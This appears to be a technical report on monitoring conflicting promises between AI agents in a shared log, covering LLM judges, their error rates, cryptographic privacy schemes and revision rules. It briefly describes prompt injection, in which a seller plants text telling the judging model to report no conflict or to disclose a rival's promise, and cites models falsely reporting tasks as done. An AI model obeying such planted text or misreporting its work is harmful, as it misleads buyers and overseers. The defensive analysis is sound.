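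The framework covers only one agent under one contract, which is its main limitation for the conflict between A and B. If each buyer signs its own contract and uses a separate Airlock, one Airlock checks the sale of 70 hours, the other checks the sale of 60, and both approve. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources to a second paper. To block the second sale, both Airlocks would have to use a single record of the seller's hours, and both buyers would have to trust that record.

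## Judging promises written in ordinary language

Solvers and proof checkers need promises written in a formal language, but agents mostly write ordinary sentences. To find conflicts between two chats, a monitor has to recognise which sentences are promises, extract their terms, choose which promises to compare, and judge whether they conflict. A language model can attempt all four steps, but it makes different mistakes at each.

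### Recognising a promise

Suppose B's agent asks about Friday and the seller's agent replies, "We can do 60 hours." B may well treat this as an offer and accept it. The reply is a statement of ability, not a promise, under the definitions in *Empty Commitments*. The paper focuses on statements in which an agent says it will act after its current turn, without waiting for the user's next message.

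A promise is empty if the agent has no tool or setting that could carry it out. The agent may lack a tool for the act, as when it offers to email a summary but cannot send email. It may not be running when the act is due, or it may promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to contact one. A checker can detect all three faults from a single reply and the agent's configuration, before anyone relies on the promise.

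The test consisted of 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered them in set-ups with different tools. With no tools and no description of their own limits, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and falsely reported that the job was done in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol avoided failure mostly by declining or asking a question. It failed in only 4.4% of replies, but it also judged those replies itself. A scheduling tool cut the smaller models' failures to 14.8%, but they still sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool.

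Two people labelled 300 of the smaller models' replies to check the software that finds promises. When the software reported a promise, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies that contained one. A conflict can be detected from a log only if both promises are recorded. If a monitor had a 69% chance of catching each promise, and its misses were independent, it would record both only 48% of the time.

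A market would also need a broader definition of commitment. When the researchers tested their detector on an older set of everyday conversations, in which accepting an offer counts as a commitment, it found only 20% of the commitments. Their narrower definition was reasonable for a study of reminders, but most sales become binding when somebody accepts an offer.

### Extracting the terms

*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicting rules in one US police department's roughly 84 policy documents. A language model first rewrites each document as a list of one-sentence requirements. It left out the line "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", probably because the line describes a schedule and contains no word like "must". A seller's message that "the machines are yours from noon" could be left out in the same way. Software errors,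 such as overwritten text, did more damage in an early run, losing 67 of the 127 related pairs before any model could compare them.

Inconsistent names for the same thing can also make contradictions harder to detect. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports that they limit its method, and traces every contradiction its detector missed in legal documents to the extraction stage.

Extraction can also keep the wrong details. In *RegDivergence-101*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of drug-testing requirements from the American and European regulators and asked whether they agreed, diverged, or covered something only one regulator addressed. The model scored 0.83 out of 1 when it compared the full texts, but 0.66 when it first reduced each text to a structured obligation and compared those. In one pair, the American regulator recommends 15 years of follow-up after gene therapy,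 while the European one decides case by case. Both requirements were listed as "recommended" in the extracted records, so the system reported agreement.

Some terms are missing from the message because the parties settled them in an earlier contract. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted 88% of the terms that researchers had hidden from a contract, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. Accuracy fell when the models did not have the rest of the contract, and a log entry with one sentence from a chat is closer to that case. Even a good prediction is a guess about what the parties agreed, so a monitor should label it as a guess.

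### Choosing what to compare

Finding two conflicting rules is harder than recognising the conflict once they are side by side. Baker and colleagues' more thorough system identified 88.5% of conflicts when given the right pair of rules, but 61.5% when it had to search two documents for the pair. A version that needs less computation searches the whole library for passages with similar wording, and it found about 42%. For example, a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty conflicts with one requiring uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither was among the other's twenty closest matches.

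A monitor may split a long log among several copies of a model. Fukui (2026) tested this approach in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* by planting 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration and another sent disputes about termination to a Tokyo court. Nine capable models missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document. When five copies each read a part and software combined their reports, the models missed 74% to 100%.

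In the main experiment, the labels telling each copy what to read did not match the documents. Fukui corrected them and repeated the test with one model, whose detection rate still fell from 87.5% to 15%. A log monitor should therefore divide the entries by seller, resource and date. If it divided them by filing time, the promises to A and B could easily go to different readers.

Some conflicts involve more than two promises, such as three sales of 40 hours each from a stock of 100. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on sets of statements about the locations of objects that could not all be true. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of cases and the reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. Some models can evidently handle groups of statements when every statement is precise. For hours, though, ordinary software can add the numbers without error once it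 has them.

### How well models judge

ContractNLI, a 2021 collection of contracts, tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Models of the time were worse at recognizing contradictions than support, especially where an exception reversed a general rule.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) altered more than 7,500 contracts, for example by inserting vague terms or conflicting clauses, and asked models whether anything was wrong. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) planted plot holes in short stories and compared models with people at finding them. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that another part of Wikipedia contradicts.

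| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 302 pairs of police rules, 26 of them in conflict | Found 88.5% of conflicts; 40% of alarms were right |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 pairs of drug-testing requirements | 0.81 out of 1 on diverging pairs |
| Fukui | 16 planted contradictions in four long documents | Nine capable models found 62% to 79% |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Contracts with planted vague terms | Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92%, but only half its alarms were right |
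| Ahuja and colleagues | 414 short stories, half with a plot hole | Best model 76% correct, the same as people |
| Semnani and colleagues | 955 facts from Wikipedia | Best system ranked a contradicted fact above a consistent one 75% of the time |

The human score in the story test came from nine English students, who each judged part of a sample of 50 stories. They rarely reported a plot hole that wasn't there, but they overlooked details. Models made more errors of interpretation, such as treating a character's bluff as an inconsistency, which would be a concern if they were judging negotiations. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model got only 61% right.

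That was in early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. They would probably do better, but a buyer cannot assume that every new release improves this skill. When Baker and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.8 in the final step, conflict detection fell from 88.5% to 42.3%. They had tuned the instructions for the older model, which partly explains the drop. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) also found no steady improvement across five generations of models from each of two developers. The models had to find faults in engineering requirements, and the best Anthropic model caught a median of 47% of the faults experts had identified.

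Scores on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters found that 34% of contradictions inserted into papers did not flow naturally with the surrounding text. The police rules are real, but models supplied most of the labels and people checked only the disputed ones. Without a reliable answer key, it's hard to tell whether a judge that reports more contradictions is more thorough or just raising more false alarms. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), an older tool found five contradictions in ten privacy policies and set-ups with language models found 31 on average, but nobody had established how many there really were.

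### Why most alarms would be false

A small error rate becomes a large problem when conflicts are rare. A log of 1,000 promises contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose 10 of them conflict, and a judge detects 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It finds 9 conflicts and raises 4,995 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right is

9 / (9 + 4,995) ≈ 0.18%,

or about 1 in 556. For half the alarms to be right, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in 55,000.

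Most of those comparisons are unnecessary, because a sale of machine-hours on Friday cannot conflict with another company's delivery of soda in March. Suppose the promises fall into 100 groups of ten, and the promises in each group share a seller, resource and date. Comparing promises only within their group requires 45 comparisons per group, or 4,500 in total.

| What the monitor compares | False alarms | Conflicts found | Alarms that are right |
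|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,995 | 9 | 1 in 556 |
| Pairs within a group | 45 | 9 | 1 in 6 |
| The same, if wrong names hide 2 of the 10 conflicts | 45 | 7 | 1 in 7 |
| The same as the second row, with the error rates of Baker and colleagues | 553 | 9 | 1 in 63 |

Filtering removes 99% of the false alarms, but it can miss a conflict if the extraction step gets a resource or date wrong. The last row is there because a 1% error rate is probably optimistic for pairs that resemble each other. The police system wrongly reported a conflict in 34 of 276 pairs, or 12%, and many of those pairs dealt with related subjects.

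The monitor could also give all ten promises in a group to one reader and ask it to find any conflict. That takes 100 readings instead of 4,500. If the ten conflicts lie in different groups, a reader that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the 90 clean groups will raise 18 alarms, half of them correct. The reader might miss more conflicts than it would when comparing pairs, as Fukui's single readers did, but it might also notice the three sales of 40 hours.

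Computing cost is a minor obstacle. Baker and colleagues paid about $13 to judge 4,807 pairs, and judging all 499,500 at that rate would cost about $1,300. Somebody then has to review the alarms. At five minutes each, this would take 417 hours for 5,004 alarms, or 4.5 hours for the 54 left after filtering.

### Vague and misleading wording

"Priority access on Friday" might mean first place in the queue or service before customers on the free plan. If the seller promises it to both A and B, the promises conflict on the first reading and may be compatible on the second. A promise of "best efforts" doesn't guarantee any particular number of hours, so the seller can make it to several buyers. Whether the seller can also make a firm sale to somebody else depends on how much effort the best-efforts buyers are entitled to expect.

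A model that has to answer "conflict" or "no conflict" must choose one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Using a model this way assumes that there is one correct answer and that a good model can supply it. For "priority access" there may be no such answer, and it would be more useful to report that the promises conflict if "priority" means first place. Models asked to flag unclear wording may also flag wording that is clear. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a study of instructions for writing software, only about half of the requirements that models labeled ambiguous were in fact ambiguous.

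A promise can be deliberately vague and still honest. For example, a seller that cannot predict breakdowns has a fair reason to write "about 60 hours, capacity permitting". The economists Bernheim and Whinston argued in 1998 that when a court cannot verify some of what matters in a deal, the parties may do better to leave other terms open too. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) cites this work and research on strategic vagueness in corporate acquisitions.

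A dishonest seller can use the same phrase to oversell. It can tell B's agent in chat that the hours are safe but file only the hedged version in the log. A judge that then finds no conflict has read the entry correctly, but B has bought a weaker promise than it thinks. B would be better protected if it saw the judge's reading of the entry before paying.

The entry can also contain text aimed at the judge. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, and it may follow a command in the material. A seller could add a sentence saying that an auditor has already cleared the entry and that the reviewer should report no conflict. If the judge reads entries in batches, the sentence could also affect its verdicts on other promises. None of the tests in the table of results included such attacks, so their scores are little evidence of how well a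 judge performs when someone is trying to fool it. The log still preserves the attempt under the seller's signature.

Judges also disagree when nobody is trying to mislead them. The two people who labelled the drug-testing requirements gave the same answer for 90% of pairs, and a language model's labels on a smaller sample were much less consistent. The same model can also give conflicting answers to one question. In a test on the order of legal events, *Time as Structure* reports that models gave incompatible answers for 32% and 52% of pairs when the question came in two forms. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests for this instability with nine versions of each question about 138 insurance-contract items, and concludes that large-scale training on text does not adequately prepare models to judge ordinary meaning.

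### Reducing the errors

The most effective remedy is to record each promise in a fixed format when the deal is made, like the records for A and B, and log it beside the original wording. The language model then only has to check that each record matches its own text. That takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 499,500, so a 1% error rate produces about 10 false alarms. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a similar check that compares contract clauses with a standard template to find anything that one contains and the other lacks. The log should keep the original wording because a record marked "recommended" may omit the 15 years.

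Both parties should sign the record. Signing settles whether "We can do 60 hours" was a promise and gives B a chance to object to "capacity permitting". Two agents can still sign the same words and mean different things, and B's agent may miss the same things the seller's agent missed. The rules must also specify which version counts if the record differs from the original text.

The seller's agent could check its own messages before sending them. In *Empty Commitments*, having the model rewrite replies that the checker flagged lowered the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when the model had no tools and by 12.5 points when it had a scheduler. This would help an honest seller, but a dishonest one would leave the checker out.

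Using several models helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. If two models each had the error rates in the first example and their mistakes were independent, flagging only the pairs that both marked as conflicts would find about 8 of the 10 conflicts and raise only 50 false alarms across all pairs. Real models are trained on much of the same text and misread the same vague phrases, so the gain would be smaller.

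People are well suited to making the final check because they are better at rejecting a false contradiction than at searching for a real one. Semnani and colleagues ran their system on 700 random facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them. Eight experienced editors also found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the tool than without it. In *LegalWiz* (2025), software likewise narrows the candidates and people confirm them. However, appealing to a person takes time, and a ruling may come too late for a buyer who needs machines on Friday.

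### Warnings and automatic penalties

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Suppose it costs B $20 to ask the seller about a possible conflict, and B saves $1,000 by learning of a real one in time. If one alarm in six is right, B spends $120 to find each real conflict and saves $880 overall. If only one in 556 is right, B spends about $11,000 per real conflict and should switch the warnings off. Baker and colleagues use their system only to advise human reviewers. They tell the reviewers, as buyers would also need to be told, that most reported conflicts are false and that a report of no conflicts does not prove the rules consistent.

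Holding a payment for a day while a person reads both promises is also defensible, if the seller can recover the cost of a mistaken delay. Automatically forfeiting a deposit is not defensible, because with one alarm in six correct, five of every six forfeitures would punish a seller for a conflict that did not exist. If the money went to the buyer, the buyer's agent would also have a reason to word its acceptance so that the judge reported a conflict. A penalty that no person reviews should rest on evidence that software can verify exactly, such as two signed statements for the same slot.

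## Finding conflicts without revealing the promises

Every check so far requires somebody to read the promises, and many companies would refuse to publish theirs. Rivals who read the seller's entry for B would learn which customer to approach, how many hours to offer and, if the entry includes a price, what price to beat. The law may also forbid disclosure. Privacy rules stop lenders from sharing customer data, according to *Key Trade Documents and Data Elements on the Frontlines* (ICC DSI, 2024), a case study from an International Chamber of Commerce initiative. This makes it hard for lenders to notice when two of them have lent against the same goods. Companies with large Bitcoin holdings have similar objections to publishing their wallet addresses. *The Treasury Proof Ledger* (Puente and Puente, 2025) mentions that publication gives attackers a target, lets traders act just ahead of a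 large transfer, and leads outsiders to misread routine movements.

Log entries reveal a lot even when their content is hidden. A burst of entries from the seller on Monday suggests that Friday is filling up, and an entry with B's public key identifies the customer. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the example of frequent checks against a trading limit, which reveal that somebody is trading. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that during the negotiation before a promise, an agent's concessions and response times reveal information about its limits even when cryptography hides the limits themselves.

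The sequence numbers that let B find all the seller's promises also let a rival count them. Participants can reveal less by filing in fixed batches, adding dummy entries and changing keys often. However, batches delay the warning to B, and new keys undermine the numbering.

### Fingerprints of assets

The simplest method is to file a hash of the asset instead of its name. When the seller books machine 5 for A, it files the hash of "machine 5, 11 December 2026". If it also books that machine for B for the same date, it has to file the same hash, because B knows the machine and date and can check the hash. A monitor sees the match without knowing which machine it is.

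But outsiders can guess a promise by hashing every possible text and looking for the results in the log. Ten machines and 365 dates allow only 3,650 texts, which a laptop can hash in a fraction of a second. Invoices are only somewhat harder. If a rival knows the supplier and the customer but has to try 1,000 invoice numbers and every amount up to $100,000, to the cent, a good graphics card can hash all ten billion combinations in under a minute. Adding random digits to each text before hashing would stop the guessing, but A and B would add different digits, so their entries would no longer match.

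A keyed function is like a hash function that also needs a secret key. Equal texts still give equal fingerprints, and nobody without the key can test a guess. If every participant holds the key, though, every participant can guess. An oblivious function keeps the key on a server that never sees the text:

1. B's agent turns the machine and date into a number x, raises it to a secret random power r, and sends xʳ to the server.
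2. The server raises this to its own secret power k and returns xʳᵏ.
3. B's agent cancels r, which leaves xᵏ, and files that as the fingerprint.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to recover an exponent from the result. The server's operator can't tell what x was, B's agent never gets k, and A's agent gets the same xᵏ from a different r. A rival has to send the server a request for every guess, and the server can limit requests. At 100 a day, trying all 3,650 combinations takes 37 days, although testing ten machines for one Friday still takes only ten requests. The operator can use k to test guesses without limit, so dividing the key among several operators would be safer.

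Comparing fingerprints detects a conflict only when two promises name the same asset. It would miss 130 hours sold from a pool of 100, because no two of those promises name the same thing.

### Registries of financed invoices

Lenders already use fingerprints to detect invoices that have been sold twice, a problem much like a double-booked machine. A supplier that must wait three months for payment can sell the invoice to a lender for cash now, and a dishonest supplier can sell it to two lenders. Small Indian firms sell invoices on five online platforms, which financed 170,263 invoices and bills worth 363 billion rupees in July 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Entity-wise TReDS Statistics* (2026). Rules that the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued in June require sellers to declare that nobody else has financed the goods. Lenders can check that declaration against a registry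 of fingerprints.

Trade Treasury Payments' *MonetaGo and TReDS’s role in India’s factoring industry* names four of the five platforms as users of a registry run by MonetaGo. Those four financed all but 346 of July's invoices. MonetaGo launched the registry on a blockchain in March 2018, moved it to another in 2021, and stopped using blockchains in May 2024 because of their limits on scale, speed and cost. The registry now uses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area of the hardware.

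Swift's *Trade Finance Validation Service* describes a version for the thousands of banks on Swift's messaging network. Lenders send selected details of each document, and MonetaGo hashes them and looks for exact or partial matches. Partial matches help when a supplier changes one field, and a registry can find them by also hashing several combinations of fields. Since MonetaGo does the hashing, lenders depend on the protected hardware to keep the details private until they are hashed.

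Little public evidence shows how many duplicates the registry catches. According to the company release *MonetaGo’s Fraud Prevention Technology Enables India Factoring to Expand MSME Financing Capabilities* (International Factoring Association, 2026), MonetaGo's solutions have prevented "tens of billions in losses" since 2018. The release gives no count of duplicates to support that figure.

Singapore's banks opened a registry using MonetaGo's technology in June 2023, after several commodity traders had collapsed amid accusations of fraud. DBS and Standard Chartered led the project. A DBS manager told the trade-finance magazine GTR that more than 40 participants had joined and that the system had flagged a number of possible duplicates. But GTR's *Singapore’s anti-fraud trade registry eyes expansion* cites market sources who said that lenders filed too few transactions to catch duplicates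 reliably, and that some large lenders did not use the registry routinely. If two lenders each file half their deals, chosen independently, the registry holds both copies of only a quarter of the duplicates. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Trade Finance Registry* acknowledges that the registry also does not yet cover deals made outside Singapore.

Agents could use the same method for anything with a standard identifier, such as a numbered machine. Agreeing on the identifiers may take some work. ICC DSI reports that lenders have struggled to agree on how to describe the same trade documents.

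### Nullifiers

Outsiders can guess a fingerprint because it depends only on facts they may know. A nullifier also depends on a secret that belongs to the asset's owner. Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who pays whom, uses nullifiers to prevent double-spending. Penumbra's *Notes, Nullifiers, and Trees* explains a similar design.

Each coin, called a note, appears on the chain only as a cryptographic commitment, a value that hides the note's contents and that nobody can later open to different contents. A Merkle tree stores all these commitments. To spend a note, the owner computes its nullifier from the note and a secret key, then publishes the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the nullifier belongs to some note in the tree and that the spender has the right to spend that note, and it reveals nothing else. Nobody else can tell which note was spent, but spending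 it again would produce the same nullifier, and the Zcash Foundation's software for running the network rejects any repeat. Penumbra warns that if a note had two valid nullifiers, its owner could spend it twice.

The data centre could issue the seller one note for 100 machine-hours on Friday. To promise A 70 hours, the seller publishes the note's nullifier and creates two new notes, one of 70 hours for A and one of 30 for itself. A proof shows that the new notes add up to the old one, without showing the amounts. The seller can't also create a note of 60 hours for B, since it has only 30 left and reusing the first note would repeat its nullifier. If A no longer needs its hours, it can pass its note back.

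This detects conflicts over pooled hours, which plain fingerprints miss, and B discovers the problem before paying. But everybody has to trust the data centre to issue notes only for hours that exist. The scheme also can't detect a promise that the seller makes in a chat without a note.

### Electronic cash that identifies a double spender

Nullifiers prevent double-spending only if the recipient consults the chain before accepting payment. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1988), by David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor, describes electronic coins for shops that cannot contact the bank during a sale. The coins keep an honest customer anonymous but reveal the identity of anyone who spends a coin twice.

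Suppose the customer's account number is 47. The customer splits it into pairs of numbers, where each pair adds up to 47 ignoring the hundreds, and seals each number inside the coin with a cryptographic commitment. (The original scheme uses a similar operation on binary digits.) When the customer pays, the shop picks at random which number in each pair the customer must open.

| Pair | Left half | Right half | First shop sees | Second shop sees |
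|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 65 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 13 | 34 | 34 | 13 |
| 3 | 90 | 57 | 90 | 57 |

Each half alone is a random number, so one payment reveals nothing about the account. After two payments the bank has both halves of pair 2, which add up to the account number, 13 + 34 = 47. Pair 3 confirms it, since 90 + 57 = 147 has the same last two digits. A double spender escapes detection only if both shops pick the same halves. The chance of that is one in eight with three pairs and about one in a million with twenty.

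To stop customers from sealing someone else's number, the bank asks for twice as many pairs as it needs and has the customer open a random half. It then signs the rest without seeing their content, so it can't later connect the coin to the customer who withdrew it.

If a coin stood for machine 5 on Friday, the seller could use it with both A and B while neither buyer was connected to the log. The data centre, as issuer, would identify the seller once both buyers had filed what they saw. By then B might already have gone without its machine time, so the scheme provides evidence for a penalty more than it protects B. Some later schemes expose a signing key instead of a name. Anonymity also matters less when a buyer knows which company it is dealing with, though it would still hide honest bookings from rivals who read the log.

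### Proving that a hidden total fits

A seller can also prove that its total is within capacity without handling each hour like a coin. Gopalakrishna uses a kind of cryptographic commitment, named after Torben Pedersen, that anyone can add up without opening. It seals a number v as

C = vG + rH,

where r is a random number and G and H are publicly known points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Without r, a reader could compute vG for every v up to 100 and see which one matched. With r, even unlimited computing power would not reveal v from C, which is reassuring in a log that keeps its entries for ever.

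For the promises to A and B, the seller files

C₁ = 70G + r₁H and C₂ = 60G + r₂H.

It privately gives A the numbers 70 and r₁, so that A can recompute C₁ and confirm that the entry counts all its hours. After the first promise, anyone can calculate

100G − C₁ = 30G − r₁H,

which seals the 30 hours left. The seller attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed number is between 0 and 127, the range of a seven-digit binary number. After the second promise, the calculation gives

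100G − C₁ − C₂ = −30G − (r₁ + r₂)H.

The seller would now have to prove that −30 is between 0 and 127, which it cannot do. It must also prove that each promised quantity is in range. Otherwise it could log a fake promise of −60 hours to make room for B.

In Gopalakrishna's tests on one ordinary cloud processor, a proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. In the main case study, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. The software did not produce a proof for a $12.5 million order, and 2,000 attempts to forge part of a proof failed.

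However, that proof covers one order at a time. Two orders of $7.35 million would each pass, although they total $14.7 million. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) similarly describes how an agent can prove that a purchase is within its user's price limit. Catching overselling would require an agent to prove that the sum of its promises to different parties is within a limit, as in the calculation for A and B.

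The proof also doesn't show that the sealed value matches the record it should have come from, as Gopalakrishna stresses. To address this, Gopalakrishna proposes a certificate from protected hardware that identifies the program that read the value. The certificate and the proof refer to each other, so nobody can swap either. The tests used a mock certifier instead of the hardware. The right program could still receive false data unless it had a secure connection to the original record.

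The seller could also leave a promise out. *Provisions*, an earlier scheme that Puente and Puente discuss, lets a Bitcoin exchange prove that its coins cover its customers' balances without revealing any single balance. Customers have to check that the exchange included their balances, and A would have to check that the seller included its 70 hours. Puente and Puente add that such proofs usually cover one institution at one moment, so several institutions could count the same coins. A seller and the data centre that rents it the machines could likewise both count the same hours.

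A yes-or-no answer also reveals information. If the seller can't prove that it has room for 60 hours, B knows that fewer than 60 are left. B can find the exact number in seven questions by asking about different quantities, because seven answers distinguish 128 possibilities. The seller would need the right to ignore repeated requests.

### Comparing private lists and sums

Promisees can also look for conflicts by comparing their own records. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose two lenders have secret powers a and b. The first sends xᵃ for each invoice x on its list, and the second sends yᵇ for each invoice y on its own. Each then raises the values it receives to its own secret power and shares the results. An invoice on both lists gives xᵃᵇ whichever power was applied first. A dishonest lender can add guesses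 to its list to learn whether the other lender has those invoices. Forty banks that compared lists in pairs would need 780 comparisons, so a central registry is more convenient.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate an agreed function of their private data and reveal only the result. Suppose the seller has sold 70 of Friday's 100 hours to A and 20 to C, and B wants to know the total sold. A and C privately agree on a random number, say 45. A reports 70 + 45 = 115 and C reports 20 − 45 = −25. B adds these and gets 90, so it knows that 10 hours are left but not how many A and C each hold. (In practice the random number would come from a far larger range.) If B already knew that A was the only other customer, the total would reveal A's quantity.

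*Octopus* (2020) does this to catch people who take out loans from many lenders with no intention of repaying. A lender asks the others for an applicant's total debt without revealing who the applicant is, and the applicant must authorise the query. In a test on more than 800 servers, a query took about half a second on average. The method is close to what B needs, but C could falsely claim 90 hours to make the seller look fully booked. To prevent this, the computation could accept only promises that the seller has signed, but checking signatures on hidden data would slow it down.

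| Method | Who learns what | Whom users must trust | Cost | Conflicts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Readers see matches, and can guess the assets | Nobody, for finding matches | Negligible | Oversold pools; one asset under two names |
| Oblivious fingerprint | Readers see matches; the key server sees who asks and how often | The key server's operators | One exchange per entry | The same as for a plain hash |
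| Nullifier | Readers see that somebody used a note | The issuer of notes | A proof per booking | Promises made without a note |
| Electronic cash | The issuer learns who used a coin twice | The issuer of coins | Dozens of sealed numbers per coin | Promises made without a coin |
| Proof of the total | Readers see that the total fits, and when the seller files | Whoever vouches for capacity | About 600 bytes and a few milliseconds per proof | Omitted promises; false capacity |
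| Private set intersection | Each party sees shared items and the length of the other's list | The other party, to submit its real list | Grows with the lists and the number of pairs | Oversold pools |
| Secure sum | The party that asks sees the total | The others, to report truthfully and not pool their data | About half a second per query in *Octopus* | Promises that nobody reports |

### Conditions and ordinary wording

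Conditional promises need more than one sealed number. In the electricity example, the seller promised 50 hours to A, 50 to B if the price is above 20 cents, and 50 to C if it is not. It can seal two quantities for each promise, one for each price range: 50 and 50 for A, 50 and 0 for B, and 0 and 50 for C. The quantities in each range add up to 100, and the seller proves each total separately. Every further price limit adds a total, so readers can work out how many limits the contracts contain from the number of totals. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions produce about a million totals, which would take nearly two hours to prove at Gopalakrishna's speed.

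Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that any statement with a short ordinary proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, as Gopalakrishna recounts. But complicated conditional promises may have no short proof of consistency, so the seller might have no practical way to prove they are consistent without revealing them. There is therefore even more reason to restrict the conditions agents may use in a private log than in a public one.

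Promises in ordinary wording are even harder to check for conflicts. "Machine-hours" and "compute time" have unrelated hashes, even when they mean the same thing, and adding up quantities can't determine whether two promises of "priority access" conflict. The seller could in principle run a language model on its hidden promises and prove that the output was "no conflict". Gopalakrishna leaves this out as too slow, citing about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, the 4,500 comparisons that remained after grouping a log of 1,000 promises would take 47 days. The proof would also show only that the model produced this output, and such models are often wrong about conflicts.

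Running the model in protected hardware would be much faster. The model would read both promises and release only a verdict, but the parties would have to trust the hardware's maker and inspect the model's instructions. One party could plant text in its own entry telling the model to disclose the other party's promise, so the surrounding software should release only "conflict" or "no conflict". Even then, a rival could submit a series of invented promises and work out the hidden terms from the verdicts.

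It is easier never to show the language model other parties' promises. The seller and B can privately agree on a record in a fixed format, as they would for a public log, and file only the sealed quantities. Software can then check the total.

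## Telling a revised promise from a conflicting one

On Tuesday afternoon, A's agent may tell the seller that it no longer needs its 70 machine-hours, and the seller may then sell 60 hours to B. An honest seller would do this, but the log now holds the same two signed promises as if the seller had sold 130 hours when it had only 100. If the market treats one machine on one date as a slot, the record looks even worse, because the seller has signed the same machines over to two buyers. Software that automatically punishes double bookings would punish the seller even though A had given up its hours.

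The log therefore has to record how promises end as well as how they begin. Six kinds of change to a promise are legitimate, and each should leave its own evidence.

| Change | Whose signature it needs | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of an offer before acceptance | The promisor's | The withdrawal, and no earlier acceptance |
| Expiry | Nobody's | A deadline in the original entry, and no acceptance or payment by then |
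| Release | The promisee's | A release that names the promise |
| Agreed replacement | Both parties' | A new promise that names the old one |
| Correction of an error | Both parties', if it changes what the promisee gets | The corrected entry, naming the faulty one |
| Recovery from a stolen key | That of whoever vouched for the key | A notice cancelling the old key, and the new key |

Corrections need the promisee's signature because otherwise a seller could dismiss any promise it regretted as a typing error. If the seller's agent writes 700 hours instead of 70, the promise of 700 should count until A signs the correction. This is awkward for an honest seller, but A can see that a company with 100 hours to sell did not mean to promise 700.

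Stolen keys are harder to handle. A seller needs a way to disown promises that a thief signed with its key, but if reporting a theft automatically cancelled past entries, the seller could escape a bad deal by filing a false report. A safer rule is to block the key from signing anything new once a theft is reported, and have a person decide which recent entries came from the thief.

### Rules for replacing an entry

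Four rules cover most of these cases.

1. An entry that changes an earlier one names it by its hash.
2. Once a promise binds, only the promisee can release it, or somebody the promisee has named in a signed entry.
3. The old promise and the new one both count until a witnessed checkpoint covers the release.
4. A promise can have only one replacement, and a released promise stays released. If the parties want it back, the promisor signs a new one.

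The fourth rule creates a slot, so a seller that signs two different replacements for the same promise has equivocated.

Here is how the rules work when A cancels in chat but files its release late.

| Time on Tuesday | Event | Hours counted for Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The seller promises A 70 hours | 70 |
| 14:00 | A's agent writes in chat that it no longer needs them | 70 |
| 14:05 | The seller promises B 60 hours | 130 |
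| 14:10 | B's agent looks up the total and holds its payment | 130 |
| 14:30 | A checkpoint covers A's signed release | 60 |
| 14:31 | B's agent looks again and pays | 60 |

B loses 21 minutes. If A's release doesn't arrive until Wednesday, the apparent conflict stays on the record overnight, and a monitor can't tell whether the seller trusted A's message or sold first and then talked A into a release. The rules could allow a day's grace before any penalty, but sellers that oversell on purpose would also get that day to look for a buyer willing to grant a release, which may or may not be bad.

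The seller can avoid the problem by making its promise of 60 hours to B conditional on A's release appearing in the log by Wednesday noon. Only one of the two promises can then fall due, so a monitor counts only the larger, 70 hours, and raises no alarm.

A's release carries A's sequence number, not the seller's, so B's agent could read all the seller's entries without finding it. This error is safer than missing a promise, which hides a conflict. If B's agent misses the release, it only underestimates the seller's free hours, and a seller with hours to sell has good reason to point out the release.

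### Whether agents recognise a valid release

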